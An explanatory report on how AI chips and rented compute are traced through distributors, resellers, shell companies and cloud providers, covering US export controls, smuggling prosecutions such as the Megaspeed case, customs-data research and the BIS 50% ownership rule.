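# Tracing AI chips and computing power through resellers, shell companies and cloud providers

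## What does it mean to trace AI compute to its origin?

AI chips are high-end processors for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 and B200. A chip may change hands several times and cross several borders between the factory and its final user. Tracing AI compute, or computing power, means working out which companies a chip has passed through and who ultimately uses it. Most of the practical experience comes from US export controls, which since 2022 have required a licence to sell the most powerful chips to China, and from the smuggling that followed. Epoch AI, a research group, has compiled allegations of diverted or missing chips with a combined computing power equal to almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025.

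Tracing AI compute means answering two separate questions. The first is which sellers a chip passed through and where it is now. A good answer is a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held the chip at each step. The second is who is behind an order. If a company asks for 500 servers, for example, the answer is the name of whoever is funding the purchase and needs the servers. That name may not appear anywhere in the sale papers.

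Answering one of these questions may not answer the other. Invoices can show every company that held a server without showing that the last one bought it for somebody else. Ownership research can identify the person behind a purchase, but the servers may already have left the country by then.

### From chip design to rented computing

People use "compute" to mean several things that a tracer has to keep apart. A chip is the processor itself, and a module is a chip mounted on a board with its power and data connections. A server is a complete computer, often containing eight such modules, and a data centre is a building that supplies thousands of servers with electricity and cooling. Rented compute is time on those servers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes this "remote access" as using chips in another company's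 data centre, typically for rent, without receiving any hardware, software or technology. Customs officers can count servers at a border, but no hardware crosses it when a customer logs in from abroad. Hardware can also be hard to trace, because anyone can open a server and sell its modules singly, and a record that lists only whole servers won't show where the modules went.

The production steps below come from Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), and the sales steps mostly from Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. A single Nvidia chip might travel like this:

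1. Nvidia designs the chip. A foundry, which is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, produces it on a disc of silicon. Nvidia uses TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea.
2. SK Hynix, Micron or Samsung supplies the memory. A packaging technique called CoWoS places processor and memory side by side on a shared base, so that data moves quickly between them.
3. Subcontractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the final product.
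4. A server builder, for instance Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, fits the modules into servers.
5. A distributor buys stock and passes it on to resellers. There are only a few major distributors, among them TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics.
6. A reseller sells to the end customer, or to another reseller. Resellers are numerous, mostly smaller, and work all over the world.
7. The operator of a data centre installs the servers.
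8. A cloud customer rents time on them, possibly through yet another company that rents in bulk and sublets.

Many chips skip some of these steps, but the number of steps matters less for tracing than the number of firms at each one. A few large companies handle all the early steps. From the resellers onward, the chain branches into many small firms under many legal systems, and an investigator has to request records from each one.

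### Who sells to whom

Avellar and Grunewald distinguish between customers who buy directly from a chip designer such as Nvidia, those who buy from a server builder, and those who buy through distributors and resellers. Distributors rarely sell directly to end customers. Customers can also rent the same chips from a cloud provider instead of buying them.

Nvidia's accounts give some idea of how much is sold through each channel, though they divide revenue by kind of customer. In the three months to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) took in $96.2 billion. About 51% came from what it calls hyperscale customers, roughly the largest cloud and internet companies, and 42% from AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. These shares do not correspond exactly to sales channels, because Nvidia lists cloud providers among both its direct customers and its indirect ones, who buy through somebody else. In the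 quarter to April 2026, three unnamed direct customers accounted for 54% of revenue, according to Nvidia's report for that quarter. Records from a few companies would therefore cover a large part of Nvidia's first sales, but they would not necessarily identify the users, since a direct customer may itself be a server builder or a distributor.

Even Nvidia's accounts give limited information about where its chips go. Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer has its head office, and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. On that basis, all countries outside the United States, Taiwan and China together accounted for only $1.3 billion of revenue in the July quarter. Yet National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that observers have regularly placed Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top ten importers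 of AI chips. Presumably much of that hardware arrives through companies with head offices in other countries. For Taiwan, home to many contract manufacturers, Nvidia also estimates where the end customers are, although even Nvidia, with the best view of the whole supply chain, is relying on an estimate. Its *Segment Information*, a note to its annual accounts, puts 76% of fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers down to end customers in the United States and Europe, which leaves about a quarter for end customers elsewhere.

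### The US controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the country's controls on goods with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. BIS also keeps an Entity List of parties that may receive controlled US goods only under a licence, which BIS usually refuses. The EAR cover resales abroad as well as the first shipment out of the United States, so a reseller in Singapore or Dubai can break US law without dealing with an American company.

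Four dates mark the main changes for AI chips:

- **October 2022:** BIS placed controls on advanced computing chips and on computers containing them, chiefly to limit China's access, in a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) later amended.
- **October 2023:** BIS tightened the performance test, extended the licence requirement to 43 countries by the count in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), and applied it anywhere in the world to companies whose ultimate parent has its head office in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
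- **May 2025:** BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 measure that would have required licences worldwide and that BIS never enforced.
- **November 2026:** With the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS extended the controls to large-scale renting of compute by Chinese companies and added five countries, Malaysia and Singapore among them, to the licence list.

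US export controls still allow some advanced chips to be sold to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. Nvidia then received licences for small quantities of its H200, but had earned nothing from them by its report for the April quarter. It had earlier earned about $60 million from licensed sales of a weaker chip, the H20. The A800 and H800 did not need a licence until October 2023. Finding an Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre therefore does not by itself prove smuggling. Someone has to establish when the chip was exported, who exported it, and whether a licence covered it.

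### One buyer acting for another

In an invented example, Firm B develops AI in country B, and selling it advanced servers requires a licence. Firm B sets up Quill Holdings, a shell company, which has no staff and no business beyond holding shares. Quill owns Harbour Cloud in country A, where local buyers need no licence. Harbour Cloud has an office, a website and a few paying customers, and it tells a reseller that it wants 100 servers for its own service. It is a front company because it presents a real-looking business to hide the true buyer. Firm B is the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership. Its founder, who holds most of its shares, is the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the companies, whatever names appear on their papers.

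If Harbour Cloud takes delivery and forwards the servers to country B, it commits diversion, which means moving goods to a destination or user other than the declared or permitted one. A chain of custody that continues past the first delivery would expose this.

Now suppose that the servers never leave country A, and engineers at Firm B use them over the internet. The chain of custody is complete and every address on it is correct. If country B is China, though, the sale still needed a licence under the October 2023 rule, because Harbour Cloud's ultimate parent is Chinese. Only ownership research would reveal this. If Firm B had instead paid an independent businessman in country A to buy the servers for it, there would be no chain of ownership to find. The investigator would have to trace the payments or find out who was using the machines.

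### The channels in the smuggling cases

The prosecution of Greg Lui involves both kinds of tracing. Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a technology company near Los Angeles. On 1 October 2026 the Justice Department announced his arrest over servers containing US-made AI chips that allegedly went to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that he and others gave manufacturers false papers naming users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, then used freight forwarders to send the servers on to China. Exports to Malaysia and Singapore did not require a licence at the time.

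One order shows how the evidence fits together. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) draws on the indictment to describe an order for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million, from an unnamed US manufacturer. A packing list recorded their shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. On its own, the list would have suggested a lawful delivery, but in an email an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. Citing bank records, prosecutors say that Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies in Malaysia. They allege that the Chinese government was among the final buyers.

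These remain allegations. The newspaper could not reach Lui for comment, and the court papers available at the time listed no lawyer for him. In a statement carried by NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, Nvidia called smuggling "a losing proposition" and said its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions.

In the Lui case, the servers allegedly passed from a US manufacturer to a small trading company and then to forwarders abroad. In a larger case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three men linked to the server builder Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars to China. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty. The alleged smugglers do not appear as direct customers of Nvidia in either account, which fits the idea that diversion happens further down the supply chain, where sellers know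 less about one another. However, two prosecutions are weak evidence for a general rule, and both come from cases in which investigators obtained documents or witnesses. Prosecutors outside the United States also bring cases. In Taiwan, they indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300 to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

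### Who wants to know, and why

Export enforcement is the most immediate reason to trace chips, and it can work with partial information. Avellar and Grunewald think following every chip's full paper trail is infeasible, and suggest checking a random sample instead. They consider a check worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive, even if a determined smuggler could still get around it.

Other people want tracing as a way to oversee the training of very large AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms and finished models, which are easy to share. Chips are physical objects that a regulator can count, and they come from a highly concentrated supply chain. A large training run also needs thousands of them, in facilities that draw a lot of power. The paper discusses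 several options for oversight, including an international registry of AI chips. It also warns that such oversight could expose private and commercial information and concentrate power, and it proposes leaving out small-scale computing.

Future international agreements on AI would require much more. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance. They propose tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centres, partly because covert sites may be hard to detect and partly because developers may become able to train one model across many smaller sites. This means first locating the chips, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keeping them under watch. The likely cheats are well-resourced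 governments, and clusters of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a forbidden training run. A few thousand chips missing from the records would be an ordinary enforcement problem for BIS but could defeat the purpose of such a treaty.

Buyers also have reasons to trace compute. A data centre that buys from a reseller may want to know that the seller obtained the servers lawfully, and since November 2026 it also has to consider whom it serves. Chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises those who finance, own, operate or supply data centres that their most immediate task is to check whether their customers are owned or controlled from restricted countries.

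## How can a shipment be followed from the factory to the data centre?

Most of the evidence for a chain of custody is ordinary commercial paperwork that buyers, sellers and carriers produce to get paid or clear customs. An investigator later collects these documents and checks whether they agree. Avellar and Grunewald describe this check in two stages. An auditor first compares the order, invoice and export papers with the licence, if the sale needed one, to see whether the parties, quantities and destinations match. The auditor then uses transport and warehouse records to check whether the goods moved as declared.

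### The documents

A sale of servers by a US company to a data centre in Malaysia would usually leave these records:

| Record | What it contains | Who holds it | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Product, quantity, price, delivery address | Buyer and seller | Investigators; auditors, if a party agrees |
| Commercial invoice | Goods, price, names of the parties | Seller, buyer, freight forwarder | Customs in both countries |
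| End-user statement | The buyer's declaration of who will use the goods, where and for what | Seller | BIS |
| US export filing | Exporter, recipient, goods, value, destination | Exporter or its forwarder | BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs |
| Air waybill or bill of lading | Contents of the shipment, sender, recipient | Carrier, forwarder, sender, recipient | Customs |
| Warehouse receipt | Date and quantity of goods that arrived | Warehouse and its customer | Investigators; auditors, if a party agrees |
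| Data-centre inventory | Installed machines, ideally by serial number and rack | Data-centre operator | Inspectors or auditors whom the operator admits |

An air waybill covers air freight, and a bill of lading covers freight by sea or other transport. Freight forwarders often combine several customers' goods into one shipment. The airline's waybill may then name only the forwarder, so an investigator needs the forwarder's separate waybill to find the real sender and recipient.

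BIS can consult the US export filing without asking any company. The exporter or its forwarder submits the filing through a government system before the goods leave, and receives a transaction number as proof. The filings are not public, so a reseller or journalist cannot look them up. They cover only goods leaving the United States, so there is presumably no filing for a server shipped straight from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia, even though the EAR can apply to that server.

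The data-centre inventory has the weakest legal basis. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the general record-keeping rules in the EAR do not require inventory logs. BIS required logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres in its Validated End User scheme, which approved sites in advance to receive chips, but the November 2026 rule abolished that scheme, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS has the authority to review the other documents, but Avellar and Grunewald say it is unclear how systematically it does so.

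A shipment from 2024 shows how these records can contradict one another. The Wire China reports that Hao Global bought 60 baseboards for H100 chips from Lenovo for $10.8 million that October. A baseboard connects up to eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of processor Nvidia sells as AI chips), so the order may have covered as many as 480 chips. Hsu, who acted for Hao Global, told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the actual buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November a courier collected the goods from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore, then Hong Kong.

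In Lenovo's files this would have looked like a domestic sale, which needs no export licence. The courier must have known that the goods were going to Hong Kong. Anyone holding both sets of records could have seen the problem, but the records belonged to different companies. The export papers were apparently unreliable too, since the US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* alleges that Hsu and others misclassified the goods and their recipients. It also cites more than $50 million in bank transfers that originated in China, so investigators had evidence from payments as well as shipping papers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), relying on a plea deal in the case, counts 1,776 H100s as believed to have reached China.

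### What serial numbers add

Investigators can follow individual machines by the serial numbers that manufacturers put on racks, servers and modules. If the same number appears in the seller's shipping record, the warehouse receipt and the data-centre inventory, an investigator can follow a single machine through all three. An invoice for 60 baseboards does not identify which 60 they were. Transport documents often give only the number of packages and their weight, so the link may depend entirely on the records at either end of the journey.

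In 2026, a server rack holding 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow China to buy, turned up in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that assembled the rack, used the serial numbers to trace it to a customer in Malaysia, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte had shipped the rack there as a sample unit in late 2025 and had later made some smaller deliveries. Financing documents linked the rack to a Shanghai facility associated with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company.

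The serial numbers therefore established where the rack started and ended up, but not who had moved it in between. Gigabyte's spokesperson said that the company had obtained all the required permits and had signed agreements barring resale to restricted destinations. The company has asked the customer, whom it has not named, for an explanation, and says it will stop supplying that customer if it confirms a breach. A seller's records generally end with delivery to its direct customer. After that, the seller has only the customer's promise to rely on, unless it has negotiated a right to inspect.

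The importing country may know even less. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its know-your-customer records so that the authorities could monitor what happened to the chips. The Malaysian government also acknowledges that it has no specific law to stop the chips from being physically re-exported.

Serial numbers can also mislead. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants stuck serial-number labels on dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for a first screening, then switching on a sample of chips to verify their identity with a cryptographic key inside the hardware. This takes more time and requires access to the building.

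Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks "low" in effectiveness when used alone and on-site inspections "high", mostly for reasons that these cases illustrate. People can forge documents, and companies can hide behind obscure corporate structures. To follow chips past the first foreign buyer, an investigator needs that company's records and often its government's help. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think document checks are mainly useful for confirming that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries do not sell directly to prohibited customers. They expect the checks to work only against evaders of low to moderate sophistication.

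The rating seems reasonable for checks used alone, but the documents also matter for stronger methods. Inspectors can confirm that a building holds the right chips only if they have a record of which chips should be there.

### Tracing from customs data

Researchers and journalists have no access to most of these papers, so they often turn to customs declarations, in which traders describe the goods, state their value and weight, and name the sender and recipient. Declarations from some countries appear in commercial databases, which researchers can search for product names such as "H100". They then look for companies that import a restricted chip and later export the same item to Hong Kong or China.

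C4ADS, an American nonprofit funded mostly by the US government, published one of the most detailed studies of this kind in September 2026. C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records. In the trade data, it found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of about $270,000 each.

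Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that the shipments included A100s, H100s and chips from the AD102 series. Some travelled from Taiwan to Vietnam, where chip-testing plants provide a plausible reason for the trip, and some of those continued to Hong Kong. Two companies there, Profit New Limited and ELB International Limited, dominated the imports. Profit New traded $8.7 million of chips in a single day in March 2025, possibly to get ahead of the tighter US controls that followed in April. If that day's trade is part of the $13.4 million, it makes up about two thirds of the total.

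*China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), by the project All Eyes on Wagner, traces parts of the same route. It identifies six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060, in export data. One trail leads from Taiwan through Etron Vietnam to ELB in Hong Kong, which received lots of 8 and 16 A100s. In earlier work with the New York Times, C4ADS had also found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers with restricted chips from Taiwan and send similar hardware on. The two groups' agreement on the Hong Kong importer is somewhat reassuring, although they may have used the same records.

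Customs data are circumstantial evidence even when they are accurate. If a company imports 16 A100s and exports 16 A100s a month later, they are probably the same chips, but only serial numbers would confirm it. A customs entry also does not show whether the companies had a licence or knew who the final buyer was, so it does not prove wrongdoing by Profit New, ELB or Etron.

Shipment records can also be incomplete, inaccurate or vague. Some high-value shipments in the C4ADS data had no figures for weight, freight, insurance or cost, and some import values were suspiciously round numbers. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* reports that the research company WireScreen found records of a Chinese reseller, Runli, sending semiconductors and servers to Russia. Runli had advertised restricted Nvidia servers to Russian customers, but the records did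 not name the maker of the processors, so WireScreen could not confirm that any shipment contained the restricted servers.

False descriptions are probably the biggest limitation. In October 2026 Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.1 million. Someone had allegedly declared them as electronic components, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. That cargo was worth almost as much as all 50 shipments in the C4ADS study, and a search for Nvidia product names would have missed it. C4ADS thinks its figures almost certainly understate the true volume, since it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention. Its method mostly catches traders who describe their goods honestly, and large smuggling operations have strong reasons to misdescribe theirs.

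Purchase contracts can show who bought the chips at the end of the route. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reviewed Chinese contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. One state institute bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Many of the chips were part of large orders that included other products. These contracts are good evidence that Chinese institutions could still get the chips, but they do not show how or when each chip entered the country. C4ADS's published examples list models and quantities but not serial numbers, so nobody can match them to the 50 shipments.

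### Comparing imports with installed chips

Another test is to compare the number of chips a company has imported with the number it has installed. Any imported chip that is not in a data centre or a warehouse needs an explanation, unless the company has a record of selling, returning or scrapping it.

The best-known example is Megaspeed, which grew out of a Chinese gaming business and became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia within a few years. Its suppliers included the California server builder Aivres, according to trade records described in IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners*. Bloomberg reviewed trade records and found that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs, from its founding in 2023 to November 2025. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. Epoch AI,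 which quotes both figures, values the difference of 50,000 chips at about $1.7 billion. It estimates that these chips had as much computing power as 111,000 H100s, because most of them seem to have been newer Blackwell chips.

Electricity offers a rough cross-check, since chips that are running need power and a data centre can supply only so much. Suppose that each GPU needs between 1 and 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. This is an assumed range for illustration, as the true figure depends on the model and the building. The calculation is then:

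- 136,000 GPUs would need 136 to 272 megawatts.
- 86,000 GPUs would need 86 to 172 megawatts.
- The missing 50,000 would need 50 to 100 megawatts.

A gap of that size should be visible in principle, because it amounts to a sizeable data centre. But the power ranges for 136,000 and 86,000 chips overlap. A site drawing 136 megawatts could be running 136,000 GPUs at 1 kilowatt each or 86,000 at about 1.6 kilowatts, so an investigator needs to know the mix of models before the power figure is much use. The figure also only limits how many chips can run at once. Chips still in boxes don't show up in it because they use no electricity.

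A data centre's capacity is more useful as evidence when it is clearly too small for the hardware a company has bought. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that US officials noticed a mismatch between the capacity of Megaspeed's disclosed data centres and the volume of its imports. Prosecutors use the same reasoning in the Super Micro indictment, alleging that the buyer could not have stored or used as many servers as it ordered. Epoch AI believes that this buyer is not Megaspeed.

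The gap of 50,000 suggests that a large number of chips were not in the places that Nvidia inspected when it inspected them. It does not prove that they went to China. There are several innocent explanations that an investigator would have to rule out:

- **Timing.** The import total runs to November 2025. Chips that arrived after Nvidia's visits would appear to be missing.
- **Storage and transit.** Some servers may have been in warehouses, on their way to a site, or back with a supplier for repair.
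- **Other owners or sites.** Nvidia counted hardware that Megaspeed owned. Servers that it had lawfully sold to another company, or kept at a site Nvidia did not visit, would not be in the total.
- **Double counting.** If a server enters Singapore and later moves to Malaysia, it can appear in import records twice.
- **Conversion.** Both totals may depend on estimates of how many GPUs a given server or rack contains.

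Storage and timing could easily explain a gap of a few thousand chips, but 50,000 is more than a third of everything Megaspeed is known to have imported. Nvidia also had no obvious reason to count too few, since it had sold to Megaspeed and had said it had found no evidence of diversion. But the import figure comes from trade records with the weaknesses described above, and Epoch AI's model of smuggling allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips were diverted. Comparing the serial numbers of the chips that suppliers shipped to Megaspeed with those found at its sites would do much to settle whether any were.

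### The Megaspeed case

The US Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list the following month, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Other sellers could not necessarily check the list, and it did not affect the chips Megaspeed already had.

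Seventeen months passed before the US government put Megaspeed on a public list. On 17 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments announced an investigation into possible criminal conduct. The Justice Department was by then leading the criminal investigation, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

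BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies could divert advanced computing products to unauthorised users, which is a lower standard than proof that they did so. The Justice Department had not charged Megaspeed at the time of the listing. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that it complies with US and local law. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation and argues that media reports about it contain claims without verifiable evidence, according to Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China*. Another listed company, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which called the listing "erroneous" and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

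Nvidia's chief executive used to say that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. After he testified to two congressional committees in late 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks said the chief executive now accepted that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Interfax-Ukraine's *Мін'юст США запросив допомоги у Nvidia у розслідуванні можливої контрабанди чипів*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia for information related to Megaspeed and Super Micro. The department was treating Nvidia as a witness, and Nvidia said it was cooperating with all government requests. The chief executive's reported admission was about Nvidia's chips in general and does not establish what happened to Megaspeed's.

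Reuters reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They cover $13.3 billion of contracts for Nvidia hardware, some with Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, according to Durva More's *Nvidia AI chip deals worth $13.3 billion linked to Alibaba subsidiary*. The records do not identify the final users of the computing power, and they contain no evidence that the hardware was delivered to China. They are consistent with a business that supplied Chinese companies with computing power from data centres abroad, which earlier US rules did not fully cover. Such a business would need the chips to stay in Southeast Asia, so it would not explain why 50,000 of them seemed to be missing.

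The Information alleges smuggling on a much larger scale, reporting that a network of companies including Megaspeed and its subsidiary Speedmatrix helped to move about 240,000 chips into China. Reuters could not verify this. Megaspeed's known imports total only 136,000 GPUs, so many of the chips would have had to come through other companies or through shipments missing from the trade records. The chip models also differ. The Information describes H100s, H200s and some A100s, whereas the chips missing from Megaspeed's sites seem to be mostly Blackwells. The two reports overlap only in part at best, so it would be a mistake to add their figures together or treat one as confirmation of the other.

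The effect of the Entity List addition is also disputed. Some entries on the list carry Footnote 4, which extends the licence requirement to foreign-made goods that use US technology. BIS had applied the footnote to Chinese companies it listed over their access to advanced AI processors, but not to Megaspeed and the other six. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that without the footnote the listing will have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia's processors, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

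BIS rejects this reading. Its spokesperson, Thomas Wackman, said that exporting any advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever the chips came from. Gulf News' *Commerce Department adds Singapore firm and six others to entity list* reports that a Commerce official also argued that BIS did not need the footnote because its authority already extended to every exported AI chip.

BIS seems to be right about the most advanced chips. A separate part of the EAR already covers them worldwide, wherever they are made, and BIS kept that provision in its November 2026 rule, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains. Sales of these chips to most companies in Singapore and Malaysia now need a licence anyway, but listing a company means that BIS starts from a presumption of refusal. McGuire's objection is stronger for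 less powerful foreign-made GPUs, networking chips and other data-centre equipment, some of which Megaspeed may still be able to buy without a licence.

None of this directly affects the hardware Megaspeed already has. Malaysia's trade ministry has said it will advise data centres there not to provide space, infrastructure or services to the seven companies, which could make the existing servers harder to operate. Singapore is running its own investigation. It does not enforce unilateral US export controls, but says it will prosecute fraud and breaches of its own laws.

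## How can the real owner of a buyer be found?

To find out who is behind the company named in the shipping records, analysts combine company registers, stock-exchange filings and other public records into a chart of who owns whom. "Owner" can mean several things, and each export rule uses a different definition.

In the invented example of Harbour Cloud, the legal owner is Quill Holdings, because its name is on the share register. The ultimate parent is Firm B, and the beneficial owner is Firm B's founder. A company can also control another without owning most of it. If Firm B held only 30% of Harbour Cloud but could appoint most of its directors, it could still decide where the servers went.

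| What the rule tests | Rule | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the buyer is the listed company itself | Entity List in its current form | A subsidiary with its own legal identity |
| Whether listed parties own 50% or more of the buyer | BIS "affiliates rule", currently suspended | A company that a listed firm controls with 49% |
| Where the buyer's ultimate parent has its head office | Licence requirement for advanced chips, announced in October 2023 and in force since November 2023 | An independent businessman who buys for a Chinese firm |
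| Which individuals own or control a company | Company-transparency laws, often with a threshold of 20% or 25% | A nominee who hides the arrangement |

No rule in the table automatically requires an export licence because of control alone. The head-office test matters most for AI chips, and BIS restated it in guidance of 31 May 2026. Some exporters had apparently thought that BIS stopped enforcing it along with the AI Diffusion Rule. According to National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, the guidance confirms that a company in Singapore, the United Arab Emirates or Malaysia still needs a licence if its ultimate parent has its head office in China.

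Nvidia's accounts illustrate how much the choice of test matters. The company used to report sales by the customer's billing address. In November 2025 it switched to the location of the customer's head office, which revealed that another $7.9 billion of its 2024 sales had gone to companies with head offices in China, according to Outlook India's *How Nvidia Chips Reach Firms With Chinese Ownership Despite US Curbs*.

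### The 50% calculation

Traditionally, a company's listing on the Entity List did not extend to its "legally distinct" subsidiaries. The listing covered a branch trading under another name, but not a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary unless BIS listed it too. BIS was concerned that listed companies could create new foreign companies and buy through them.

In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the affiliates rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). It extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which one or more listed parties own a combined 50% or more, directly or indirectly. BIS copied the threshold from the Treasury's financial sanctions, partly because many exporters already had systems to check it.

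Suppose that L is on the Entity List and owns 50% of B, and that B owns 50% of C. L's economic share of C, meaning its share of C's profits, is 0.50 × 0.50 = 25%. The rule does not use that figure. It tests one company at a time:

1. L owns 50% of B, so B becomes a restricted company.
2. B is now restricted and owns 50% of C, so C becomes restricted as well.

If C held half of another company, D, the rule would cover D too, although L's economic share of D would be only 12.5%.

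Small changes in the shareholdings can reverse the result:

| Shareholdings | L's economic share of C | Does the rule cover C? |
|---|---|---|
| L has 50% of B; B has 50% of C | 25% | Yes |
| L has 49% of B; B has 50% of C | 24.5% | No |
| L has 49% of B; B has 100% of C | 49% | No |
| L has 49% of B and another listed firm has 1%; B has 50% of C | 24.5% | Yes |
| L has 50% of B; B has 30% of C and L has another 20% directly | 35% | Yes |

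The rule therefore covers a company in which L has a 25% economic share, but not one in which it has 49%, because it applies a fixed threshold at each step. BIS asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower, but a lower one would have the same problem at a different percentage, and sellers would have more shareholders to investigate.

The calculation is less reliable when a nominee holds shares in their own name on someone else's behalf. Suppose L transfers 1% of B to a friend, who agrees to pass on the dividends and vote as L asks. The share register now lists L as owning 49%. If the friend's shares still belong to L in substance, the rule presumably still covers B, since it includes indirect ownership. A seller who relied on the register would then reach the wrong answer and could be liable, because BIS can penalise breaches without proving fault.

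The rule deals with some of these cases through red flags, so a seller should check further if a listed party holds a large minority stake in the buyer or shares directors with it. If the seller knows that a listed party owns part of the buyer but cannot establish how much, it must resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an applicable exception. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* notes that the rule still depends on ownership, not control. The rule also applies only to foreign companies. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* confirms that it excludes a company incorporated in the United States even if a listed Chinese firm owns all the shares.

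### Is the affiliates rule in force?

The affiliates rule is not in force as of early December 2026. It applied for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025). The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*. On 9 November 2026, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 to match an extension of the truce. BIS did not change or repeal the rule, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), so the requirements will return after 10 January unless BIS acts again.

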